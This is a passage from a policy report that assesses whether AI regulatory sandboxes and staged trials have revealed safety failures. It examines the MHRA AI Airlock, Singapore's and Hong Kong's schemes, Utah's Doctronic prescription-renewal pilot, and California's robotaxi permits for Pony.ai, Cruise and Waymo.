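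These figures do not show how many patients were at risk. Much of the out-of-scope text may have been harmless, and clinicians have to review every note before it enters the patient's record. But workshop participants worried that people check less carefully once they trust a product. They suggested tracking how long clinicians spend on each review and how much they edit.

### Workshops and updates

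A workshop can suggest how a product might fail, but not how often it does. At one workshop, Numan, a digital health company, presented an AI assistant for people trying to lose weight. Participants thought that several low-risk features could together turn a wellness product into a medical one. An assistant that remembers a person's symptoms, explains their blood results and follows them over months comes close to monitoring a patient, even if the company never intended it to.

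Other discussions concerned failures that an average can hide. DeepX, which makes software for assessing skin lesions, asked how to monitor the software's accuracy across skin tones when British data on darker skin are scarce. Octopath's software for examining tissue samples detected about 91% of the cases it was meant to find. Because that rate varied noticeably from week to week as the patients changed, a short trial might have overestimated it.

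Two further products had tests as well as workshops. Panakeia compared two versions of its software for analysing bowel cancer samples, to see whether an update that improves accuracy should need a new regulatory assessment. NHS England worked on a tool that summarises patients' records at discharge. Under its monitoring plan, a proposed update cannot go ahead if it pushes hallucinations or missing information past a set threshold. Other developers could copy this rule.

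### Who checked the Airlock's results?

The firms ran all of Phase 2's virtual and real-world tests and analysed the results themselves. In the pilot, the MHRA did not see the datasets behind the tests or the products' technical files. It considered this appropriate because it was looking for gaps in the regulations, not deciding whether to approve the products. But the published failure rates come from companies that would benefit from low ones. TORTUS deserves some credit for reporting unflattering results.

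Independent evaluations of both phases focused on how the sandbox worked for those involved. Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham led the first, which drew on 29 interview sessions. Participants found the pilot open and collaborative, but several thought it was too short to examine their problem fully. Some also valued the publicity and added legitimacy. These could mislead buyers, because the MHRA had not verified that any of the products were safe.

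The research agency Woodnewton evaluated Phase 2 and found similar satisfaction. The technical experts thought tests should last six to twelve months. The most consistent complaint was that the Airlock had not yet led to clear guidance or changes in policy. Neither evaluation repeated a test, so outsiders still have only the firms' measurements.

The Phase 2 report makes 31 recommendations, many of them for the MHRA. One is for rules that let manufacturers agree in advance on which updates they can make without a new assessment. Draft regulations on this appeared while the agency was writing up the results, so it is hard to tell how much the Airlock contributed. Phase 3 has three years of funding, and the MHRA promises longer and more ambitious tests in *AI Airlock*.

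### Schemes that test working applications

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot separated the tester from the developer. A government agency and the AI Verify Foundation launched the pilot in February 2025, pairing 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports. Outside testers have less reason than developers to choose easy tests, although they may want the client to hire them again.

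The pilot's report, published that May, covers testing methods more than product failures. It recommends choosing tests to fit how people will use the application, because a general benchmark may miss the risks that matter in that setting. It warns that suitable test data seldom exist at the start. It also advises testers to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final output, and to use AI judges with caution. The Philips case supports the advice about AI judges. In July 2025 Singapore turned the pilot into a permanent sandbox, which also covers AI agents and risks such as leaks of private data.

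Hong Kong's central banking institution and the government-owned technology park Cyberport opened a sandbox for generative AI in August 2024. Banks received computing power and feedback from their supervisor. The first group had 15 uses of AI from 10 banks, including fraud detection and customer service, and the second had 27 from 20 banks. A report on the first group discusses problems such as invented facts and recommends remedies, including basing answers on the bank's own documents. These remedies were sensible, but the industry already knew most of them. Sandbox tests also give little idea of how customers would react to a wrong answer about their mortgage.

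Britain's FCA went further with AI Live Testing, a scheme separate from its fintech sandbox. It is for firms that are ready to use AI with real customers and want help deciding what to measure and how to monitor the AI. The first group, announced in December 2025, included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. A specialist AI testing company supports the FCA. This scheme has perhaps the best chance of all these schemes of finding failures that depend on customers' behaviour. The public will learn of them only if the FCA publishes more than it did about its early fintech tests.

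### Privacy sandboxes

Norway's data protection authority has run an AI sandbox since 2021. It chose four of 25 applicants for the first round. One was the national welfare agency, which wanted to predict how long people would be on sick leave so that staff could decide whom to invite to a meeting. The sandbox concluded that the agency probably had a legal basis for using such predictions, but that its right to train the model on past claimants' data was much less certain. This legal finding was valuable, but it did not show how often the model would be wrong about the length of a person's sick leave.

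A later Norwegian case dealt more directly with safety. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology examined Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, which can search all the files an employee has permission to open. Many organisations give people access to more files than they realise, and an assistant that searches everything makes these old mistakes much easier to exploit. The university advised putting files and permissions in order before giving staff the tool, a step an organisation can take before a leak happens.

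The UK's Information Commissioner's Office has a similar sandbox. One early participant, the identity-checking company Onfido, used it to study whether its face-matching software was less accurate for some ethnic groups. The legal and safety questions overlapped, because the company needed to know whether it could lawfully use people's images to look for this bias.

### China's pilot zones and experiment bases

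China has tried out AI policy in whole cities. Between 2019 and 2021, the Ministry of Science and Technology approved 18 pilot zones for AI innovation. Local governments applied, and the ministry looked for strong research institutions, an industrial base, good digital infrastructure and local support. Fifteen of the 18 were provincial capitals or cities that answer directly to the central government. The others were Shenzhen, Suzhou and Deqing, a prosperous county near Hangzhou. Wang and Yang found a similar selection of places in policy experiments generally, and here the entry conditions practically required it.

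The zones' main purpose was to develop the industry. Economists have since used them to estimate effects on innovation and productivity. These estimates, like the figures for capital raised by fintech firms, provide little information about harm.

A second programme is more closely related to safety. In September 2021, the Cyberspace Administration of China and seven other government bodies named 92 experiment bases for "intelligent social governance". Ten cover a range of uses, and 82 specialise in fields such as education, elderly care and community management. They are supposed to study how AI affects society, including its risks. Su Jun of Tsinghua University, a leading advocate of the approach, has argued for long-running field experiments that compare people who live with a technology to people who do not.

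This design can find slow harms better than any of the European sandboxes can. For example, a school could use an AI tutor for three years and compare its pupils' concentration with that of pupils elsewhere. But public accounts of the bases mostly present model projects, and it is hard to find one that describes a harm at a particular base and what officials did about it. Internal reports may have identified harms, and the officials involved could learn from them, but a company or city outside the programme could not.

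### Safety lessons and legal lessons

Judged by the four conditions, the Airlock pilot produced at least two modest safety lessons. AutoMedica found that its tool left too many questions unanswered, and OncoFlow found that its software could make unsupported suggestions. Both recorded the fault and changed the product during development. The Glasgow result meets the exposure and record conditions if the over-reliance was real, but it led only to a recommendation. The TORTUS finding is harder to count because clinicians were already using the product in general practice, hospitals and emergency care. It could still count as a safety lesson for the next expansion if the company or its customers act on it.

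Singapore's pilot taught people how to test AI products, which should help them find failures later. Norway's sandbox produced mostly legal lessons. The sandboxes in Spain and Germany produced legal and organisational lessons, and neither country has published evidence that its sandbox found a new way for a product to cause harm.

The organisers can reply that this is what they set out to do. Article 57 lists legal certainty first among its objectives, and the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes* gives the aims as innovation, legal certainty and regulatory learning. The Bundesnetzagentur wrote in its pilot report that such sandboxes are mainly for resolving legal questions, not for checking whether a product works. It would be unfair to call the German pilot a failure for not finding faults, because its organisers weren't looking for them.

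Legal clarity can also make products safer. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. A small company that learns what these duties involve may build a better product, and Spain's guides could help hundreds of firms that never entered the sandbox. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, but it probably exists.

The defence is weaker when a legal exercise serves as evidence of safety. Under Article 57, the bodies that assess products must take a sandbox's exit report "positively into account", to speed up approval to a reasonable extent. That makes sense if the product was tested thoroughly in the sandbox. If the authority and the firm only discussed which rules apply, a faster assessment could leave less time to find faults that nobody looked for in the sandbox. The authority could reduce this risk by listing in the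 exit report which dangers it tested for and on what data, and which dangers it only discussed.

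## What has Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals shown?

Few AI sandboxes have let a system's output affect anyone's treatment. In Utah, patients have been renewing prescriptions through an AI system since around the start of 2026. The state has published the contract, the list of drugs and some early results, so outsiders can follow this live test more closely than most.

### The rules that Utah agreed not to enforce

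Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and allowed it to sign "regulatory mitigation agreements", which relax particular rules for one company for a limited time. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it cannot grant the agreements alone and needs the agency that regulates the industry to agree. For prescriptions, that agency is the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

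The company is Doctronic, a start-up that offers a free AI health chatbot and paid video visits with doctors. All three parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although the published text is still labelled a draft (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). The division promises to take no action against Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals, which would normally require a licence. It also promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI handled. Patients who are harmed can still sue.

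Utah can suspend only its own rules. Federal law does not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### How a renewal works

A renewal costs the patient $4, MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* reported. Under the agreement, it goes through these steps:

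1. The patient proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over.
3. The AI asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health.
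4. It then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a doctor.
5. In the first phase, a doctor must approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.

The AI may not start a new treatment, change a dose, or renew injectable drugs or controlled drugs such as opioids. The original list of drugs it could renew had 192 entries. It included ordinary products such as ibuprofen and vitamin E, but also antidepressants, blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats.

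### Three phases without a pass mark

| Phase | Patients, in the signed agreement | Doctors' checks | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it | Share of requests the AI approves, doctors' agreement with the AI, successful transmission to pharmacies |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients or pharmacists ask for a doctor |
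| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | The same, plus satisfaction and speed |

Press reports in January described the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, but the signed agreement set it at 250 patients in total. Utah later changed the rule. *Doctronic + Utah's AI Prescription Pilot (2026)*, an article by iatroX, a British company that makes reference software for doctors, reports that each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions before that group can move to the next phase. This is a considerable improvement, because under the original rule 250 patients on cholesterol tablets could have opened the next phase for blood thinners.

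The trial can move on only after it reaches the required number and the state approves. But the agreement doesn't specify how often doctors' decisions must match the AI's, or how many errors would stop the trial. The office or the company can end it at any time and for any reason. Officials can therefore react to a danger that nobody predicted, but this flexibility doesn't replace a stopping rule set in advance.

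Doctronic proposed the measures itself. None of them counts injuries or near misses, though the company must separately report complaints and any patient harm it learns of.

The checks in phase 3 could easily miss a rare but dangerous error. If the service handled 10,000 renewals a month and ten were dangerous, a 5% sample would include an average of one dangerous renewal every two months. By the time a doctor read that case, the patient would probably have been taking the tablets for weeks.

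### The evidence from urgent care

Deseret News (2026), citing Politico, reported that Doctronic gave Utah's regulators a comparison of its AI with human clinicians in 500 urgent-care cases. According to the company's proposal, which is part of the agreement, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study.

The AI and the clinician agreed less often on the diagnosis than on the plan. Their leading diagnoses were the same in only 81% of the 500 cases, so in at least 91 cases their plans counted as matching even though their leading diagnoses differed. That can be harmless, since two infections may need the same rest and fluids, but it means the plans could match even when the AI had misidentified the illness.

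More importantly, urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions. An urgent care clinician has to work out what is causing a new problem, while whoever renews a patient's blood pressure drug has to find out whether anything has changed since the last prescription, such as failing kidneys or a pregnancy. The study did not test whether the AI could read a pill bottle, notice that another doctor had stopped a drug, or uncover a side effect that the patient had not linked to the drug. Although the study was reasonable evidence that the AI could discuss medicine competently, it was weak evidence that its renewals would be safe.

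Utah relied on the study and on several doctors and pharmacists, who reviewed the plan before launch. The state removed some riskier drugs on their advice.

### The first five months

Utah published its first results in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* both give percentages but not the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small.

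The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor, for instance because the patient needed new laboratory tests. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, they wanted more information first, such as a test result. A second doctor reviewed those cases and usually thought the extra information unnecessary. If a renewal counts as appropriate when either doctor accepted it, 97% of the recommended renewals were appropriate.

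For every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended about 720 renewals, and the first doctor accepted 655 of them. The second doctor accepted about 43 of the rest, leaving about 22 that neither accepted.

The second review could only raise the figure, because it covered only the cases in which the first doctor had objected. If second doctors had also read the 655 accepted renewals and objected to 5% of them, both doctors would have accepted only 86% of the AI's recommendations. The 97% figure is a fair measure of how often at least one doctor would approve a renewal, but 91% is a better measure of how often an ordinary review would approve it.

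*Healthcare AI*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's slides for the state's medical board, reports that the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that many of the disagreements with the AI were normal differences of opinion.

However, the doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about dizziness, or the patient forgot to mention a hospital stay, the doctor might have had no reason to object. The state has commissioned an independent review of the data. The reviewers would learn more if they phoned some of the patients or obtained their medical records as well as rereading the conversations.

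Doctors considered the AI overcautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them. The office welcomed overcaution in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That would spare some patients an unnecessary wait, but the first few hundred cases would not have tested the tuned system. The newly approved cases would be of the kind the system had previously passed to a doctor, so the state would have good reason to restart the count of 250.

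### How much can the sample rule out?

Reviewing 250 renewals is enough to expose common errors, but estimates of rarer problems depend more on chance. If the published figures came from 250 recommended renewals, the 3% that neither doctor accepted would be seven or eight cases, and the true share could be from about 1% to 6%. Most of these cases were probably harmless, since a doctor who wants a blood test has not necessarily found a danger. The company rated none of the disagreements it analysed for its early reports above "minor-to-moderate" risk.

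Serious errors are harder still to rule out. The drug list has nine classes, and if the state's groups match them, the amended rule requires 2,250 reviewed prescriptions, or 250 per class. If reviewers found no serious errors, the rule of three would put the overall rate below about 0.13%, but the rate in any one class could still be as high as 1.2%. The class for blood thinners and related drugs contains five medicines. If only 25 of its 250 prescriptions were for rivaroxaban, the rate for that drug could be as high as 11%. These limits assume that reviewers would recognise every error and that the prescriptions are independent. Doctronic says many patients return for a second or third drug, so some of the prescriptions are not independent.

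Harm can also appear only after the review has ended. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy stated on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Hardly any of the 90-day renewals could have run out by then. A patient hospitalised with a bleed may also not think to tell the company that renewed the prescription.

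The trial also lacks a comparison group of patients who renew in the usual way, so even a reliable error rate for the AI would not show whether it is safer than a busy doctor.

### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter urging the state to suspend the trial. They had learned of the agreement only after the service started. They argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated or ineffective treatment for years.

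The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Its main argument was that doctors were still approving every renewal, so patients were getting the usual standard of care. This is a good reason to continue phase 1, but it doesn't justify beginning phase 2. Officials also reminded the members that the board is supposed to act in public meetings. The board unanimously ratified the letter at a public meeting on 21 May, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026).

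On 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addressed the medical argument over whether the AI should have to see a patient's full medical record, which can contain test results and new diagnoses that pharmacy records lack. The office acknowledged that this information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the trial covers, but pointed out that many ordinary renewals go through without it. Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills from their own records, and doctors often approve requests in bulk with little individual review. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement could exclude the people who most need another way to renew.

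The office therefore chose a compromise. Doctronic must recommend that patients share their records or have a free video appointment, but patients can decline both if they give a reason.

The comparison with ordinary care is reasonable, because patients who run out of medicine can also come to harm. The office's other main argument is weaker. It said full records would add only a little safety because the list already excluded drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum proposes blood tests for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, and current laboratory results for patients on any of several blood thinners. It also cites metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, as a medicine for which kidney tests are relevant.

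Other critics supported the board. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) wrote that renewal is not a low-risk administrative task, and the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, asked for strong safeguards. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford found it unclear how far Doctronic would be accountable if an error injured someone. The company's terms of service said it could not be held liable for medical malpractice and capped most damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the office proposed removing the malpractice term and exempting renewals from the cap.

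### Did the trial produce a safety lesson?

Utah's clearest safety improvements came from people reading the drug list. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly questioned several drugs on it. The office then proposed removing flecainide from the list and requiring regular doctor visits for people taking the steroid prednisone long term. It also proposed that, before each renewal, the AI ask patients on blood thinners about signs of bleeding, newly started drugs such as aspirin, and recent or planned operations.

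These changes meet the conditions of record, timing and change, but not exposure, because a doctor could have raised the same concerns in October 2025, before the first patient signed up. They still show the value of publishing the list and the protocol, which few of the other sandboxes have done in such detail.

The 9% of renewals that the first doctor questioned come closer to revealing a safety problem. In real cases, doctors wanted a test result that the AI did not have, and the state recorded this before anyone received medicine without a doctor's approval. If some of those results would have revealed a danger, the trial exposed a way the AI can fail. But the office attributes its new testing rules to the boards' comments and expert advice, so it is unclear whether the cases changed anything.

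Outside security testers also found potential weaknesses when people deliberately misuse the system. The office concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that firm blocks prevent the AI from dispensing controlled drugs. The testers' findings could also be a safety lesson, but the office has not published what changed as a result.

Utah has done best on timing. It has kept doctors in charge of every renewal for longer than the original agreement required, so it can still act on what it learns. The trial has been slower to produce evidence of benefit. Officials promised at the launch to track whether patients took their medicines more reliably, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The office has since postponed most such measures to the later phases.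 Without them, it will be hard to judge whether any remaining risk is worth taking.

### What has happened since June 2026?

The board held a special meeting on AI on 18 June. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), one member, James Sutton, complained that the discussion had started with how to do this instead of whether to do it. The office and the board have since set up a joint working group, which gives the doctors who first objected a regular way to question the data.

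The trial was still in phase 1 on 5 October, according to iatroX, and the state had by then removed two drugs. The agreement's first term ran until 24 October and could be extended once, by up to a year. Doctronic advertises its authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop" in its *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*. Those words describe the trial's later phases, but patients who read them could easily think Utah has already judged the AI safe to work alone.

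Utah has meanwhile extended the idea to other companies. An agreement with Legion Health covers renewals of mental health medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy justifies it by citing a shortage that leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate care. In October, Nolla Health announced a trial in which AI selects a first treatment for adults with mild to moderate acne. The trial covers only treatments applied to the skin, such as creams, and begins with doctors reviewing the AI's choices.

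Acne creams are less dangerous than blood thinners, but choosing a treatment is a different task from continuing one, so Doctronic's results will be little help in judging how well Nolla's system works. The office had also asked the medical board to help it assess about 40 further proposals for health care trials. Each new trial needs doctors to check its results, and the state has not yet published an independent review of the first trial.

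## Did staged robotaxi permits reveal failures before fleets grew?

Robotaxis, or taxis that drive themselves, are the clearest example of an AI system growing from supervised trials into large fleets. California and several Chinese cities allowed them in stages, so researchers can compare what regulators knew at each stage with what went wrong at the next.

### California's permits

Two state agencies control robotaxis in California, and cities have no vote. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may drive on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry passengers and charge fares. Its requirements apply separately from the DMV's, as the law firm Covington (2026) notes.

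The DMV issues three permits. Since 2014 companies have been able to test cars with a trained driver at the wheel. Since April 2018 they have also been able to apply for permits to test without a driver and to deploy, which means offering the service to the public. The commission has a parallel set of permits that begins with free pilot rides and ends with paid rides in driverless cars.

Until April 2026, the DMV did not require a company to drive a minimum distance at one stage before applying for the next, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). For ordinary cars, a company must now complete 50,000 miles with a test driver before it can get a driverless permit. For heavy lorries, it must complete 500,000 miles with a test driver before getting that permit, and another 500,000 without a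 driver before deployment.

Pony.ai's driverless testing in California is the best example of a stage working as intended. In October 2021, one of its cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign. A tiny rounding error had caused the software to register the car as being in the wrong place and shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The DMV quickly withdrew the driverless permit. Pony.ai corrected the code and recalled the three affected cars. This meets all four conditions for a safety lesson, because the fault was found, publicly recorded and fixed while the fleet was still tiny. Pony.ai later moved its operations to China, where it had more than 1,000 robotaxis by the end of 2025.

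### How many miles would show that a robotaxi is safe?

Fatal crashes are too rare for a small trial to measure their rate. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), written for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they matched the record of human drivers. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Autonomous cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3/1.09 × 100 million, by the rule of three) to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher.

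Measuring the death rate takes much longer than ruling out a high one. The relative error of an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of deaths, so an estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, or (1.96/0.2)². At the human rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number.

| What the miles would show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
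|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if none occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower, if it is truly 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

California's new minimum of 50,000 miles is very small by comparison. Even if a company's cars drove that far without a crash, their true crash rate could be as high as one in about 17,000 miles, or 32 times the rate of reported crashes among human drivers. The requirement can catch a car that fails constantly, but it cannot show that a car is as safe as a human driver.

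Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before releasing them. They recommended adding simulations and tests of particular situations, and suggested pilots as an intermediate step, with rules that change as evidence accumulates. In the table, differences in injury rates take fewer miles to detect than differences in death rates, and a few million miles can reveal a large difference in injuries.

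### The disengagement count

For years, the public judged robotaxi companies mainly by a different measure, how often the self-driving mode had to be switched off because the technology failed or the driver had to take over for safety. California required companies with a testing permit to report these switch-offs, called disengagements, and how far their cars drove each year. Disengagements became the standard measure largely because the DMV published both figures for every company, so anyone could divide one by the other and rank the companies.

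Those rankings were misleading. In the reports for 2022, Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors (GM), had about one disengagement every 96,000 miles, while Waymo had one every 17,000. Cruise appeared to be more than five times as good, but it lost its driverless permits in October 2023.

The number of disengagements a company reports depends on where its cars drive and when it tells its drivers to take over. Suppose one company tests on quiet suburban roads and tells its drivers to wait until a crash seems likely, while another tests downtown and tells its drivers to intervene whenever they feel uneasy. The second will report many more disengagements, even though its trial is safer and the company learns more from it. Each company also decides whether safety required a takeover, and a near collision counts the same as a minor software fault. If companies expect to be ranked,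 they have a reason to test on easy roads and intervene late.

Companies with a deployment permit also did not have to report disengagements from their public service, where the count was most needed. A driverless car has nobody to take the wheel, so it usually stops when it cannot continue. The state did not count these stops either, and the DMV learned of them only from social media and the news.

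California dropped disengagement reports in April 2026. Companies must now report their mileage, system failures and "immobilisations", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. For each immobilisation, they must state how long the car stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether other cars from the same fleet stopped at the same time. The state can use the mileage to calculate rates, and companies have much less room to interpret what counts as an immobilisation than they had with disengagements.

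Companies must also report hard braking. Counting these near misses is useful because a car that brakes for no reason can cause a rear-end crash. But the rule applies only to driving under testing permits on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. Most streets in San Francisco have a lower limit, and the largest fleet operates under a deployment permit.

### Cruise

San Francisco officials saw Cruise's and Waymo's failures before state officials did. In January 2023, firefighters smashed the window of a Cruise car to stop it from driving over their hoses. That month, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority asked the commission to reject Waymo's request to offer paid rides throughout the city, and city agencies also objected to Cruise's plans. The authority cited emergency calls about driverless cars that had stopped in traffic for minutes or hours, often on downtown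 streets and bus routes. It warned that most stops probably went unreported because they happened late at night.

The fire service told the commission in August that driverless cars had interfered with its work 55 times that year, for example by entering emergency scenes and blocking fire engines. These incidents revealed a type of failure that would become more common and more dangerous with more cars, although they did not show that the cars crashed more often than human drivers.

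On 10 August 2023 the commission voted three to one to let both companies charge for rides across the city at any hour. John Reynolds, a commissioner and former Cruise lawyer, acknowledged that the state did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers. Waymo's peer-reviewed comparison, covering 7.1 million miles, appeared after the vote and found 80% fewer injury crashes.

Within days of the approval, Cruise cars were blocking intersections and emergency crews, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV could legally do little except suspend or revoke the permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

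On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car did not detect that she was underneath and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. When Cruise later recalled 950 cars, it said the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact.

Cruise met the DMV the next morning. According to Mission Local (2023), the DMV said it had learned about the dragging from another government agency, not from Cruise. Cruise replied that it had shown officials the complete video several times. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that the company had meant to play the full video at each meeting with regulators but that connection problems sometimes prevented this. Fortune (2024) reports that the firm also found Cruise staff never mentioned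 the dragging aloud, preferring to let the "video speak for itself".

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise's other driverless cars had kept operating in the city for the three weeks since the crash. The dragging resulted from a fault in the software they all shared, so the DMV needed to know about it immediately to decide whether they should stay on the road. Smith (2024) points out that the Quinn Emanuel report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover those at GM, so it cannot show whether pressure from GM, Cruise's owner, played a part. Cruise never regained its driverless permits, and GM stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

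Earlier stages could probably have exposed the dragging without hurting anyone. A team could have placed a dummy under a car on a closed track and checked whether the car moved. Ordinary driving was unlikely to reveal the problem, because very few crashes leave a person under a car. By contrast, the small fleets had already exposed the stops in traffic. The city recorded and reported them in time, but the agency that could have slowed the expansion let it go ahead.

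The DMV's 2026 rules give the agency some of the options it lacked in 2023. It can now cut a company's fleet in a particular area, limit its hours or require a test driver to return to the car. Police can also issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, though according to the Assembly's paper, the rules specify no penalty for a notice.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes the most detailed safety figures of any robotaxi company. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It also reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, about three instead of an expected 58.

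Crash records are strong evidence that Waymo's cars prevent injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, checked the federal records independently. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people typically report to the police. The reduction was 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for humans, though the sample was small.

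Waymo's reported safety improvement depends heavily on the human benchmark. Its cars have similar injury crash rates in all its main cities, between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles, but its estimates for human drivers range from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reported improvement is therefore 71% in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco. Waymo adjusts its benchmarks for the parts of each city where it drives, but it cannot adjust them for the time of day.

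Waymo says it has not driven far enough to judge deaths separately. At the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's report, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over 271 million miles, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

Averages can also hide a fault in a new software version. Waymo combines the results of all its versions, and more than a third of its miles come from the first half of 2026. If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes over its first 10 million miles, it would add about seven crashes to roughly 180, and the overall reduction would fall by less than one percentage point. Waymo evaluates each version separately before release, but the public figures would not reveal a mistake in that evaluation.

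No one can make the same comparison for other American companies, because federal rules require them to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. IIHS counted 50 crashes involving Cruise that people would normally have reported, but could not calculate a rate. It concluded that the federal system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

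### Buses, closed ramps and a blackout

Several of Waymo's best-known failures barely affect its crash figures. In early March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, a copy of an article from The Verge, notes that such delays rarely appear in the data Waymo must report to the federal government.

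School buses are a more serious example. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign, because children may be crossing the road. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026).

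Waymo updated the software on all affected cars by 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December. The recall covered 3,067 cars (Wilson, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, 2026). The company reported no collisions. In November 2026, however, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March.

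NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents or found that the repair was inadequate. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so it could have had more incidents after the update even if its cars passed buses less often per mile. Schools and the press were also watching more closely by then. But the update did not eliminate the problem. A company can meet the condition of change by releasing a repair, but people remain at risk if nobody checks that it works.

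Waymo didn't need thousands of cars to find this failure. The law on school buses is old and clear, and the company could have hired a few buses and tried different lights, angles and road layouts on a closed track. It may have done some of this, but any such tests did not catch the failures that appeared in Austin and Atlanta. Austin could count the violations because its school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. A city without such cameras might have had the same violations without any record of them.

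Another failure appeared when Waymo expanded to new kinds of road. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, as Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. Waymo's published comparison still covers only surface streets, because it has driven too little on freeways. A separate freeway trial with test drivers was the obvious place to look for this fault.

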